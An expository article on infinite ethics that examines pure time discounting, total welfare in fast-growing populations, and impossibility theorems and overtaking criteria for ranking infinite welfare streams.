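# Comparing infinite futures with fast-growing populations when later lives count in full

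## Welfare streams, growing populations and the case against discounting

Infinite ethics, a branch of moral philosophy and welfare economics, studies outcomes in which the number of people or the length of time has no limit. One of its oldest problems concerns the long-run future. Many economists and philosophers compare policies by adding up the welfare each would produce, now and later. If civilization ends at some date, every sum is finite and the larger sum marks the better policy. But if there is no last generation, the sums for two policies can both be infinite even when one policy leaves every generation worse off, so comparing them doesn't show which policy is better.

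Economists usually keep the sums finite by discounting, which means giving later welfare a smaller weight. But a person's date of birth seems a poor moral reason to count their welfare for less. Discounting can also fail to keep the sum finite, because the total welfare of a multiplying population can grow faster than the weights shrink. In a population that starts with one person and doubles every period, each generation outnumbers all the earlier ones combined.

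The human population has never grown that fast for long. Writers on the long-term future discuss such growth because digital minds might make it possible. If a mind could run as software, people could copy it like any other program, and the population could grow as quickly as the supply of computers, at least until physical limits slowed it.

### How population enters a welfare stream

A welfare stream is a list of numbers, u1, u2, u3 and so on, in which each entry gives the total welfare of one period. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the economics of discounting, builds the standard measure of a future's value in steps. Take the well-being of each person alive in a period and add it up across people. Multiply the result by a weight for that period, then add across periods. If everyone alive in a period is equally well off, the sum across people is just the number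 of people times their average welfare:

value = w1 × N1 × a1 + w2 × N2 × a2 + w3 × N3 × a3 + ...

Here N is the number of people in a period, a is their average welfare, and w is the weight of that period. Each product N × a is one entry in the welfare stream. Without discounting, every w equals 1.

Greaves points out that anyone who multiplies by N to compare futures with different numbers of people accepts total utilitarianism, on which an extra life worth living makes the future better. An average utilitarian, who cares only about welfare per head, would not multiply by N. Much of the mathematical literature avoids the issue. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, for instance, assumes a constant population and lets each entry stand for the average well-being of one generation. The same axioms apply to lists of averages and lists of totals, but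 averages plausibly have an upper limit, whereas totals have one only if the population does.

The zero point of the welfare scale also matters. An entry of 0 stands for an empty period, or for one in which good and bad lives cancel out. Adding the same amount to everybody's welfare changes no comparison if the population is fixed, but it can reverse one if the population varies. For example, ten people at welfare 1 have a smaller total than four people at welfare 3 (10 against 12), but if each person's welfare rises by 1, the ten have the larger total (20 against 16). Total utilitarians therefore need to specify which lives have zero welfare.

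### Three reasons for giving the future less weight

Governments discount costs and benefits for several reasons, only one of which is at issue in infinite ethics. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) divides the British government's rate of 3.5% a year into 2% for a "wealth effect", 1% for catastrophic risk and 0.5% for pure time preference.

The wealth effect applies to benefits measured in money. The Treasury assumed that consumption per person grows by 2% a year, which makes people about twice as rich after 35 years, and that an extra pound gives half as much welfare to someone twice as rich. A pound of benefit in 35 years is therefore worth less than a pound today, even if welfare counts equally at all dates. A welfare stream already allows for this because its entries measure welfare, not pounds. The Treasury likewise left the wealth effect out of its 1.5% discount rate for health benefits,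 reasoning that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise.

Discounting for risk is different because a future person's welfare is uncertain if civilization may end before they are born. Multiplying that welfare by the probability that civilization survives until then is ordinary expected-value reasoning. But the Treasury's 1% is a poor estimate of that risk. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) found that the figure mixed unspecified amounts of existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of projects becoming obsolete.

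That leaves pure time discounting, which gives welfare less weight only because it comes later. At 0.5% a year, the weight halves roughly every 139 years, and a person living a thousand years from now counts for less than a hundredth as much as a person living today.

Official opinion on that last 0.5% is unsettled. The Treasury's February guidance told officials to repeat any appraisal reaching beyond 50 years with pure time preference left out. Freeman and Groom recommended keeping the 0.5%, but acknowledged that some views of welfare put it at zero and that good empirical estimates are scarce. Instead of the repeat calculation, they would have officials publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that readers can discuss fairness separately. CETEx, a policy research centre, told the same review that the rate should be zero. The government has since lowered the headline rate from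 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026).

### Ramsey's objection

The classic statement against pure time discounting is *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), by the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. He asked how much of its income a nation should save, and refused to discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones. He called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "the weakness of the imagination".

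Ramsey refused to discount future welfare, which left him with an infinite sum. To avoid it, he assumed that welfare per year has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and that a community that saves enough will reach or approach it. He then added up each year's shortfall from Bliss instead of its welfare. If the community approaches Bliss fast enough, the total shortfall is finite, and the best plan minimizes it. He derived the rule that the amount saved, multiplied by the welfare gained by spending one more pound, should equal the current shortfall from Bliss. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year saves about £300. Spending the other £200 gives a welfare of 3, which is 5 short of a Bliss level of 8. Spending one more pound would add about a sixtieth of a unit of welfare, and 300 times a sixtieth is 5.

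Ramsey conceded that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. He also assumed a constant population, and remarked in passing that a growing one would be a reason to save even more.

Greaves collects the later arguments against discounting. The basic one is impartiality, since curing a headache does the same good whatever the year. In another, a woman, Sarah, could live either in this century or the next. The later life would be slightly better for her and would affect nobody else, yet a planner who discounts may have to rank it lower. A third argument is that if the same discounting extends back into the past, a death long ago was worse than a similar death today, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people's judgments shift as time passes, and they can foresee regretting choices that they now consider right.

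On the other side, the economist Kenneth Arrow held that morality permits some partiality towards one's own generation, as it does towards one's own family. He also calculated that, under seemingly plausible assumptions, a zero discount rate on welfare would oblige people to save more than two thirds of their income for the benefit of richer descendants. That figure depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and several economists have answered Arrow by changing that assumption and keeping the zero rate. The appeal to partiality concerns what people owe to others, so someone can deny that the present generation must sacrifice most of its income and still agree that the future in which it did so would be better.

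### Koopmans and the growing population

The most important argument for discounting here rests on the conditions a ranking of infinite streams should meet, rather than on selfishness or doubts about duty. Tjalling Koopmans, a Dutch-American economist who later won the Nobel prize, took it up in *On the concept of optimal economic growth* (1965). By Lauwers's account, Koopmans admitted that he preferred, on ethical grounds, to treat generations equally. But he had also shown that a few apparently mild conditions lead to ranking streams by a discounted sum. One is continuity, which requires that small changes to a stream never shift its rank drastically. Another is that the comparison of two futures with the same first period should not depend on what that period is like. Koopmans concluded that no utility function over all possible paths could be neutral about timing and also satisfy the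 other conditions that economists took for granted.

In what he called logical experiments, Koopmans took a simple model of an economy with a steadily growing population, added up welfare per head over time at various discount rates, and looked for the best path. Ramsey's device still worked, except that Koopmans measured each path against the one that sustains the highest possible consumption per head instead of against Bliss. He found that zero was the lowest discount rate at which a best path exists when welfare is measured per head.

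That result is impartial between generations but not between people, because welfare per head gives each generation the same weight however many people it contains. A person born into a generation twice as large counts half as much. Counting people equally means multiplying welfare per head by population, which in Koopmans's model has the same effect as discounting it at a negative rate. No best path then exists. Whatever sacrifice the first generations make, the total is always higher if society waits a little longer to enjoy the proceeds, because more people will be alive to enjoy them, but if society waits for ever, nobody enjoys them. Koopmans saw no way to give equal weight to all individuals in an indefinitely growing population, and suggested that an open-ended future sets "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

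In a Nobel lecture that Lauwers quotes, Koopmans said of the distant generations who lose by discounting: "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Ord (2025) is more critical in *Evaluating the Infinite*. He treats pure time preference as a workaround for a technical problem, and objects that it changes the ranking of finite futures, where that problem does not arise.

### When a discounted sum stays finite

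Koopmans's remedy has a limit of its own. Suppose that a stream starts with one unit of welfare, that total welfare multiplies by a growth factor g each period, and that each period's welfare gets d times the weight of the period before. The weighted entries are then

1, dg, (dg)², (dg)³, ...

and the first T of them add up to (1 − (dg)^T) / (1 − dg), provided dg is not exactly 1. If dg is below 1, the term (dg)^T shrinks towards zero and the sum settles at 1 / (1 − dg). If dg equals 1, every period adds one more unit and the sum never settles. If dg is above 1, each period adds more than the last.

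If the discount rate is 1% and the population grows by 2% each period, then d = 0.99, g = 1.02 and dg = 1.0098. The weighted welfare of a single period rises from 1 to about 2.65 after a hundred periods and to about 17,000 after a thousand, so discounting at 1% slows the growth without stopping it. Raising the discount rate to 3% lowers dg to 0.9894, and the infinite sum is then about 94. For a population that doubles each period, the sum is finite only if d is below one half. If a period is a year, then at d = 0.49 a child born ten years from now counts for less than a thousandth of a person alive now.

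This undercuts a popular reply to Koopmans. The economist Partha Dasgupta observed that even if infinite sums require a positive discount rate, an arbitrarily small one will do, and Greaves rates this as perhaps the most powerful practical response to the worry. The observation is correct when each period's welfare has a ceiling, but it fails when total welfare grows by a fixed percentage without end, because the discount rate must then at least match the growth rate. However the growth ends, any positive rate gives a finite sum, even if the population multiplied for ten thousand periods before levelling off. Koopmans's own model is a boundary case. Counting every generation equally, whatever its size, amounts to dg = 1 for a constant standard of living, and the comparison stays finite only because a benchmark path is subtracted.

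### Seven example futures

Seven streams are enough to show most of the differences between the proposed ways of ranking infinite futures. A running total is the sum of a stream from period 1 to period T.

| Future | First five periods | Running totals | Total up to period T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | T |
| Doubling | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 | 2^T − 1 |
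| Delayed doubling | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 | 2^(T−1) − 1 |
| Tripling | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 2.7, 8.1 | 0.1, 0.4, 1.3, 4, 12.1 | (3^T − 1) / 20 |
| Mixed doubling | 1, −2, 4, −8, 16 | 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 | (1 − (−2)^T) / 3 |
| Cubic | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 | 1, 9, 36, 100, 225 | (T(T + 1) / 2)² |
| Early extinction | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

In the doubling future, the population doubles each period and every life is worth 1. The delayed doubling future has the same growth, starting one period later. In the tripling future, the population grows faster but each life is worth only 0.1, so its running total trails the doubling future's until period 8 and leads from then on. The mixed doubling future alternates good and bad generations, each twice the size of the last, so its running total swings more and more widely between positive and negative. In the cubic future, the population grows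 as the cube of time and each life is worth 1. Its running total is well ahead of the doubling future's at first but falls behind from period 14. Early extinction is one good period followed by nothing.

The doubling, delayed doubling, tripling and mixed doubling futures all have explosive growth, meaning their populations grow by at least a fixed factor above 1 in every period, forever. At a discount of 1%, none of the four has a finite sum. The steady future sums to 100, early extinction to 1 and the cubic future to about 594 million. The cubic sum is finite because the population's growth factor falls towards 1, so any positive discount rate eventually exceeds its growth rate.

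A steep enough discount gives all seven futures a finite value, but their ranking then depends on the exact rate. At d = 0.30 the doubling future is worth more than the tripling future (2.5 against 1), but at d = 0.33 it is worth less (about 2.9 against 10). Nobody has a moral reason to choose one of these values of d over the other.

### The basic axioms

Those who reject pure time discounting need another rule for ranking streams, and they usually begin by listing conditions that a good rule should meet. One condition, finite anonymity, expresses equal treatment by requiring that swapping the welfare of finitely many positions not change a future's value. The streams 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, ... and 4, 2, 1, 8, 16, ... must therefore rank equally, since only the first and third entries have changed places. Pure time discounting violates this condition, since at d = 0.9 the second stream is worth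 about 0.57 more.

Strong anonymity extends the requirement to every rearrangement, including those that move infinitely many positions. The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ... both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other. Strong anonymity therefore requires ranking them equally, even though good periods make up half of the first stream and a third of the second. Finite anonymity allows a rule to rank the first higher.

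The Pareto conditions express the idea that more welfare is better. Under strong Pareto, a future is better if no position is worse off and at least one is better off, so 2, 1, 1, 1, ... is better than 1, 1, 1, 1, .... Weak Pareto ranks one future above another only if every position is better off, so it ranks 2, 2, 2, 2, ... above 1, 1, 1, 1, ... but does not rank the previous pair.

Both conditions depend on what counts as a position. Philosophers use the term value location for whatever carries welfare in a comparison, which could be a person, a period or a point in spacetime. If the locations are periods, the doubling future is better than the delayed doubling future by weak Pareto, since 1 exceeds 0, 2 exceeds 1, 4 exceeds 2 and so on. If the locations are people, the same individuals could live the same lives in both futures, one period later in the second, and nobody would be better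 or worse off.

A ranking may also be incomplete, leaving some pairs of futures uncompared. The simplest ranking that satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto is what Lauwers calls the Suppes-Sen grading principle. It ranks one stream at least as high as another if finitely many swaps can make the first at least as good in every position. The principle cannot rank the doubling future against the tripling future. The tripling future has larger entries from period 7 onwards, so no finite reshuffling lets the doubling future match it everywhere. Nor can the tripling future match the doubling future everywhere, because its smallest entry, 0.1, is below every entry in the doubling future.

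The opposite ideal is a social welfare function, which gives every stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. It can therefore compare any two streams, as discounted sums can when they are finite. Whether such a function can exist without discounting depends on how compatible the anonymity and Pareto conditions are. The survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (2024) traces most of the field's impossibility results to the tension between these two conditions.

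## Theorems on what no ranking of infinite futures can do

No social welfare function, which ranks futures by assigning each one a number, satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. The first proof also assumed that the ranking was continuous, which left open whether continuity caused the conflict. Economists took almost forty years to prove the result without that assumption. A complete ranking that doesn't assign numbers can satisfy both conditions, but nobody can write such a ranking down. All these theorems concern transitive rankings, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

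### Diamond's theorem and the role of continuity

The economist Peter Diamond published the first impossibility theorem in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) and credited it to his colleague Menahem Yaari. The theorem covers infinite streams in which each period's welfare can be any number from 0 to 1. No complete ranking of these streams satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity together.

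Continuity here means that if a sequence of streams gets closer and closer to a limit, and every stream in the sequence is at least as good as a stream y, then the limit is at least as good as y too. The same must hold for "at most as good". Which rankings are continuous therefore depends on when two streams count as close.

Suppose first that streams are close if they differ only in the distant future. Swapping the first entry of early extinction (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) with the second gives 0, 1, 0, 0, ..., swapping it with the third gives 0, 0, 1, 0, ..., and so on. By finite anonymity, all these streams are exactly as good as early extinction. But they get ever closer to the empty stream 0, 0, 0, ..., because the single good period comes later and later. Continuity therefore implies that the empty stream is at least as good as early extinction, but strong Pareto implies that it is worse.

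This proof is quick because much of what is in dispute is already built into the measure of distance. If late events hardly affect how close two streams are, a continuous ranking can give those events hardly any weight. Alcantud (2012), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, notes that every ranking continuous in this sense is impatient.

Diamond's theorem is stronger because it also covers a measure of distance that gives all periods the same importance. Under this measure, the distance between two streams is the largest gap between them in any single period (strictly, the smallest number that no gap exceeds). A stream with a single good period is then at distance 1 from the empty stream however late that period comes, so the argument above fails. But continuity still lets us assign a number to every stream. To find it, we compare a stream x with the constant stream c, c, c, ... as c rises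 from 0 to 1. At 0 the constant stream is no better than x, and at 1 it is no worse. Continuity rules out a jump from worse to better, so at some level the constant stream is exactly as good as x, and by strong Pareto there is only one such level. Using that level as the value of x turns the ranking into a social welfare function, and Basu and Mitra later proved that no such function can satisfy the other two conditions.

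Lauwers regards continuity as a technical condition and calls it manipulable, since changing the measure of distance changes which rankings count as continuous. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proposed measuring the distance between two streams by adding up the welfare gaps between them in all periods and capping the total at 1. Under that measure, raising every period's welfare by a thousandth moves a stream the maximum distance of 1, so the constant streams no longer form an unbroken path from 0 to 1. Svensson showed that rankings continuous in this sense can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

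Diamond's measure also seems odd when populations grow. If every life in the doubling future were better by a millionth, the gap in period T would be 2^(T−1) millionths, which grows without limit. The two futures would then be infinitely far apart, even though the difference to each life is imperceptible.

### Basu and Mitra's proof

Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, showed that no social welfare function satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if it need not be continuous and every period's welfare is either 0 or 1.

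To prove it, assume that such a function exists and call it W. List the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5 and so on, so that each has a place on the list. Any real number r between 0 and 1 now defines two streams. In the lower stream, period n has welfare 1 if the nth fraction on the list is smaller than r, and welfare 0 otherwise. The upper stream is the same except that its first 0 becomes a 1. The first nine periods look like this for r = 0.45, with the lower stream for 0.7 added for comparison:

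| Fraction for each period | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower stream for 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper stream for 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower stream for 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

By strong Pareto, W gives the upper stream a higher number than the lower one. Each r therefore has its own interval on the number line, from the value of its lower stream to the value of its upper stream.

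Now let s be a number larger than r. The main step of the proof is showing that the whole interval for s lies above the interval for r. The lower stream for s has every good period that the lower stream for r has, plus infinitely many more, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. The only possible obstacle is the extra 1 in the upper stream for r.

If the lower stream for s also has a 1 in that period, there is no obstacle. For example, when r = 0.45 and s = 0.7, the lower stream for 0.7 is never worse than the upper stream for 0.45 and is better in infinitely many periods, so it must have the higher value under Strong Pareto.

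With r = 0.45 and s = 0.48, the lower stream for s has a 0 in period 1, where the upper stream for r has its extra 1. The fraction 5/11, 36th on the list, lies between 0.45 and 0.48, so in period 36 the lower stream for s has a 1 and the upper stream for r has a 0. Finite anonymity implies that swapping periods 1 and 36 in the upper stream for r leaves its value unchanged. After the swap, the lower stream for s is at least as good in every period and still better in infinitely many, so it again has the higher value.

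So every real number between 0 and 1 has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap. Every interval on the number line contains a ratio of two whole numbers, and intervals that do not overlap contain different ratios, so there would have to be at least as many ratios as real numbers between 0 and 1. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that a single list can hold all the ratios and that no list can hold all the real numbers between 0 and 1. There are therefore too few ratios, so W does not exist.

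The impossibility arises from requiring a real number for each stream, because the two ethical conditions create more distinctions than real numbers can represent. The same problem occurs when pairs of real numbers are ranked by the first number, with the second used only to break ties, because each possible first number then needs its own interval. Discounting avoids the problem by violating finite anonymity. At d = 0.9, the extra 1 in period 1 outweighs everything that the lower stream for 0.48 gains from period 36 onwards, so the intervals for 0.45 and 0.48 overlap.

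Allowing populations to grow does not make the task easier. A rule that covers growing futures must also cover streams of zeros and ones, and an impossibility for a small class of streams also holds for any larger class that contains it. Treating people rather than periods as the positions does not help either, since the same proof applies to an endless list of people in order of birth, each with welfare 0 or 1. The theorem does not rule out using number systems richer than the real numbers. But the usual way of handling uncertainty, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, then does not work without modification, and gambles create further conflicts.

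### Svensson's complete ranking

A ranking can compare any two futures without giving either a number. Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete rankings satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Zame sketches the argument in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007). The argument starts from the Suppes-Sen grading principle, the simplest ranking that meets both conditions.

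That principle leaves some pairs of futures unranked, such as the doubling and tripling futures. Declaring the tripling future better, and adding every comparison that follows by transitivity, cannot cause a contradiction, because the original ranking did not put the doubling future first. Declaring the doubling future better would be equally consistent. The other unranked pairs can be settled in the same way. There are too many to settle one after another, even in an endless sequence, but a lemma that the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 guarantees that a complete ranking exists. It keeps all the original comparisons, so it still satisfies both conditions.

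Almost all the comparisons in Svensson's complete ranking are added ones, for which strong Pareto and anonymity give no reason either way. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, gives the probability that these conditions rank two futures of n periods when each period's welfare is a random number between 0 and 1. Strong Pareto alone ranks them with probability 2^(1−n), and adding anonymity raises this to 2/(n + 1). For ten periods, the probabilities are about 0.2% and 18%. For a hundred periods, the two conditions together rank only about 2% of pairs, and Zame shows that the probability is zero for infinitely many periods.

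### Why nobody can write the ranking down

Szpilrajn's lemma depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory. According to the axiom, every collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each set, even if no rule identifies those members. Most mathematicians accept the axiom, but proofs that rely on it can be non-constructive, meaning that they show something exists without giving any way to find it.

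Sometimes a later proof shows how to find something that an earlier proof only showed to exist. Lauwers's survey gives the example of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that any continuous map from a disc to itself leaves at least one point in place. A well-known proof doesn't locate the point, but mathematicians later found algorithms that do. In 2003 the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that nobody would do the same for Svensson's theorem. Zame and Lauwers each proved them right, using different methods.

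Zame's argument is short when each period's welfare is 0 or 1. Take a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, and generate two streams, x and y, by tossing a fair coin for every entry. Suppose the probability that x ranks above y is well defined. Swapping finitely many entries in either stream never changes how the two rank, so by the Hewitt-Savage zero-one law this probability is either 0 or 1. The probability that y ranks above x must be the same, because both streams are generated in the same way. The two probabilities cannot both be 1, so both are 0, and x and y tie with probability 1.

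Suppose a stream x ties with almost every random stream. Let y be a random stream, and let z be the same stream with its first coin turned over. Since z is as random as y, both almost certainly tie with x, and therefore with each other. But they differ only in period 1, where one has welfare 1 and the other 0, so strong Pareto ranks the one with welfare 1 higher. This contradiction shows that there is no definite probability. Mathematicians call such a ranking non-measurable.

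In 1970 the logician Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The model obeys the usual axioms, except that a weaker axiom, dependent choice, replaces the full axiom of choice. Dependent choice permits an endless sequence of choices, each of which may depend on the earlier ones, and Zame observes that almost all of formal economics and classical analysis needs nothing stronger. Svensson's ranking does not exist in Solovay's model, so nobody can prove that it exists from those weaker axioms alone.

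Zame also proved that, even with the full axiom of choice, no formula can be proved from the standard axioms to define a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies the Pareto and anonymity conditions. This is the precise sense in which no explicit ranking of this kind is available.

Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, needed only a weaker Pareto condition, which counts improvements in infinitely many periods but may ignore improvements in finitely many. The proof takes an infinite set of dates, n1, n2, n3, ..., and divides time into blocks at those dates. The odd stream has welfare 1 in the blocks starting at n1, n3, n5, ..., and the even stream has welfare 1 in the blocks starting at n2, n4, n6, .... Each stream has welfare 0 in all its other periods. The set of dates is "even-leaning" if the ranking places the even stream higher.

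Deleting n1 from an even-leaning set swaps the two streams, apart from one lost block, so the new set is not even-leaning. If a set is not even-leaning, deleting n1, n4, n5, n8, n9 and so on produces one that is, because these deletions move infinitely many good blocks from the new odd stream to the new even stream. Every infinite set of dates therefore has some infinite subsets that are even-leaning and some that are not. A collection that splits every infinite set in this way is called non-Ramsey, and proving that one exists requires the axiom of choice.

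Lauwers concludes that Svensson's existence proof contributes "almost nothing" to ordering infinite streams. A policy debate needs criteria that people can state, so on this view the sensible response is to accept an incomplete ranking. Ord describes the same choice, between rankings that leave some pairs uncompared and rankings that are arbitrary and impossible to specify. Even if one complete ranking is correct but humans cannot describe it, Pareto and anonymity could not identify it, because countless complete rankings satisfy both and differ on pairs as simple as the doubling and tripling futures.

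### A correction to Zame

In *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) used the axiom of choice to prove that there is a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity and ranks one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. This refutes another claim in Zame's paper, that any ranking with finite anonymity must leave almost all pairs of streams either tied or uncompared.

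Their construction changes Svensson's only slightly. It puts two streams into the same group if finitely many swaps turn one into the other. It then extends the Suppes-Sen ranking of the groups to a complete ranking without ties, so streams tie only if they belong to the same group. Two random streams tie with probability zero, because any given rearrangement has probability zero of turning one into the other and there are only countably many finite rearrangements.

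Zame's mistake concerns two sets of pairs, those in which x ranks above y and those in which y ranks above x. Zame correctly showed that neither set has a measurable subset with positive probability, but then inferred that their union has none either. That inference is valid for measurable sets but can fail for non-measurable ones. Zame's other theorems still hold because they use it only after assuming measurability in order to derive a contradiction.

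The correction shows that impartiality and Pareto do not force a ranking to be indecisive, but it does less to help us choose between futures in practice. Every ranking of Greinecker and Nielsen's kind places either the doubling or the tripling future strictly above the other, but these rankings disagree about which is better.

### Weaker versions of Pareto

If strong Pareto is too demanding, a weaker condition might allow a usable rule. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, work out how far strong Pareto must be weakened if finite anonymity is kept. The answer depends on how common the improved periods are. If every tenth period improves, the improved share of all periods so far settles near 10%. If only periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on improve, there are infinitely many improvements, but their share falls towards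 zero.

| Improvements that must make a future better, if no period is worse | Can every stream have a number? | Is there an explicit complete ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| In any single period (strong Pareto) | No | No |
| In infinitely many periods | No | No |
| In a share of periods that keeps returning above some positive level | No | No |
| In a share that stays above some positive level, with finitely many welfare levels | Yes | Yes |
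| In a share that stays above some positive level, with infinitely many welfare levels | No | Open in 2020 |

The numerical result in the second row extends Basu and Mitra's theorem and comes from Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero's *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* (2009). Dubey and colleagues proved both results in the third row, and Henrik Petri found the explicit function behind the fourth in 2019. Petri's function is of little use for futures whose population grows without end, because the totals in such a stream take infinitely many values, so these futures fall in the last row.

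### Why strong anonymity is harder to keep

An incomplete ranking that people can state can satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. But strong anonymity, under which no rearrangement affects value, conflicts even with weak Pareto, whether or not the ranking is complete, continuous or numerical.

A future could contain every whole number, including the negative ones, exactly once as a welfare level. As a stream, it might run 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, .... If everyone's welfare rises by 1, the stream becomes 1, 2, 0, 3, −1, 4, −2, .... Welfare is higher at every position, so by weak Pareto the new future is better. But the new stream also contains every whole number exactly once, so it is a rearrangement of the old one, and by strong anonymity the two are equally good.

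The example does not need negative or unlimited welfare. Lauwers's survey repeats a version by Fleurbaey and Michel that uses the levels ..., 1/7, 1/5, 1/3, 1, 1½, 1¾, ..., all between 0 and 2. Moving every position up to the next level leaves the set of levels unchanged.

The conflict disappears if the welfare in each position must be a whole number no lower than 0. Ranking such streams by their lowest entry satisfies both conditions, but it ranks the steady, doubling and cubic futures as equal, because the lowest entry in each is 1. Requiring strong Pareto brings the conflict back, even if the only welfare levels are 0 and 1. A future with 99 good periods in every hundred can be at least as good in every period as a future with one, and better in infinitely many. Strong Pareto then ranks it higher, but the two futures are rearrangements of each other, so strong anonymity ranks them as equal.

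Some anonymity conditions are stronger than finite anonymity but weaker than strong anonymity. In the 2009 paper, Lauwers considered repeating a rearrangement and following where each position goes. The rearrangement by itself is compatible with Pareto exactly when every position eventually returns to where it started. In the example above, the 0 becomes 1, then 2, then 3, and never returns, so that rearrangement conflicts with Pareto.

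Exchanging periods 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, and so on moves infinitely many positions but passes the test, so a Paretian ranking may treat 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... as equal. Leaving period 1 alone and exchanging 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on also passes, and it turns 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... into 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, .... But a ranking that is indifferent to both rearrangements must treat 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... as equal, which a Paretian ranking cannot do because the second stream is worse in period 1 and the same in every other period. Anyone who wants more than finite anonymity must therefore choose which rearrangements the ranking should be indifferent to, and Lauwers found that the largest compatible collections of rearrangements are themselves non-constructive.

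### Delay in a growing future

Growth creates a difficulty even for Pareto alone. Ord inserts an empty period at the start of the stream 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., which gives 0, 1, 2, 3, .... This seems only to delay the stream. But subtracting 1 from every period of the original stream gives the same numbers, and weak Pareto over periods implies that this subtraction makes the future worse. A ranking that depends only on the stream must therefore count the delay as a loss too. Ord accepts this as a drawback of satisfying any version of Pareto.

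Delaying the steady future by one period gives 0, 1, 1, 1, .... Only the first period is worse, so strong Pareto counts the delay as a loss but weak Pareto does not. Delaying a growing stream makes every period worse, by an amount that depends on the kind of growth. For 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., each period loses one unit, a shrinking share of its welfare. For the doubling future, every generation from period 2 onwards is half as large as it would have been, so on the numbers alone the delay is almost the same as permanently halving the population. For the tripling future, each of those generations is a third as large as it would have been.

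The result resembles the preference for earlier welfare that Ramsey condemned, but involves no pure time discounting. Finite anonymity does not rule it out, because the delay shifts infinitely many entries. Even strong anonymity would not make the two streams equally good, since 0, 1, 2, 3, ... contains a 0 and the original does not.

Describing population and average welfare separately can distinguish a delay from a fall in welfare. Suppose the original future has populations of 1, 2, 3, 4, ... and each life is worth 1. After a delay, the population is 0, 1, 2, 3, ... and each life is still worth 1. If welfare falls instead, the population remains 1, 2, 3, 4, ... but average welfare is 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, .... The difference matters if people are the positions, because only the fall in welfare must leave someone worse off. However, Pareto for people can conflict with Pareto for places.

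## Ranking futures by their running totals

No explicit ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity can compare every pair of futures, but some can compare many. The best known came from growth theorists in the 1960s, who wanted to identify the best path for an economy with no final date. They compared the running totals of two futures and ranked one higher if its total stayed ahead from some date on. This method can rank almost all the example futures. If populations grow without end, however, the ranking depends almost entirely on which population grows faster.

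### Overtaking and catching-up

The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker published the overtaking criterion in 1965. It ranks future x above future y if the running total of x is higher in every period from some date on:

x1 + x2 + ... + xT > y1 + y2 + ... + yT for every T after some date

The catching-up criterion requires slightly less. One future is at least as good as another if, from some date on, its running total is never lower. It is strictly better if its total is also higher in infinitely many periods. Crespo and colleagues credit this version to David Gale (1967), while Kamaga (2017), in *Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles*, traces it to von Weizsäcker (1965) and Hiroshi Atsumi (1965).

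The two criteria give different results for the streams 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, .... The running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, ... for the first and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, ... for the second. The first stream is one unit ahead after every odd period and level after every even one, so catching-up ranks it higher and overtaking leaves the pair unranked.

Lauwers describes overtaking as a kind of agreement among hypothetical societies. There is one society for each date T, made up of only the first T generations, and it prefers whichever future gives it more total welfare. One future overtakes another if all but finitely many of these societies prefer it.

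Swapping finitely many periods changes a running total only until the last swapped period, so both criteria satisfy finite anonymity. They violate strong anonymity because reordering infinitely many periods can change how a future ranks. For example, from period 5 onwards, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has a higher running total than its rearrangement 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ....

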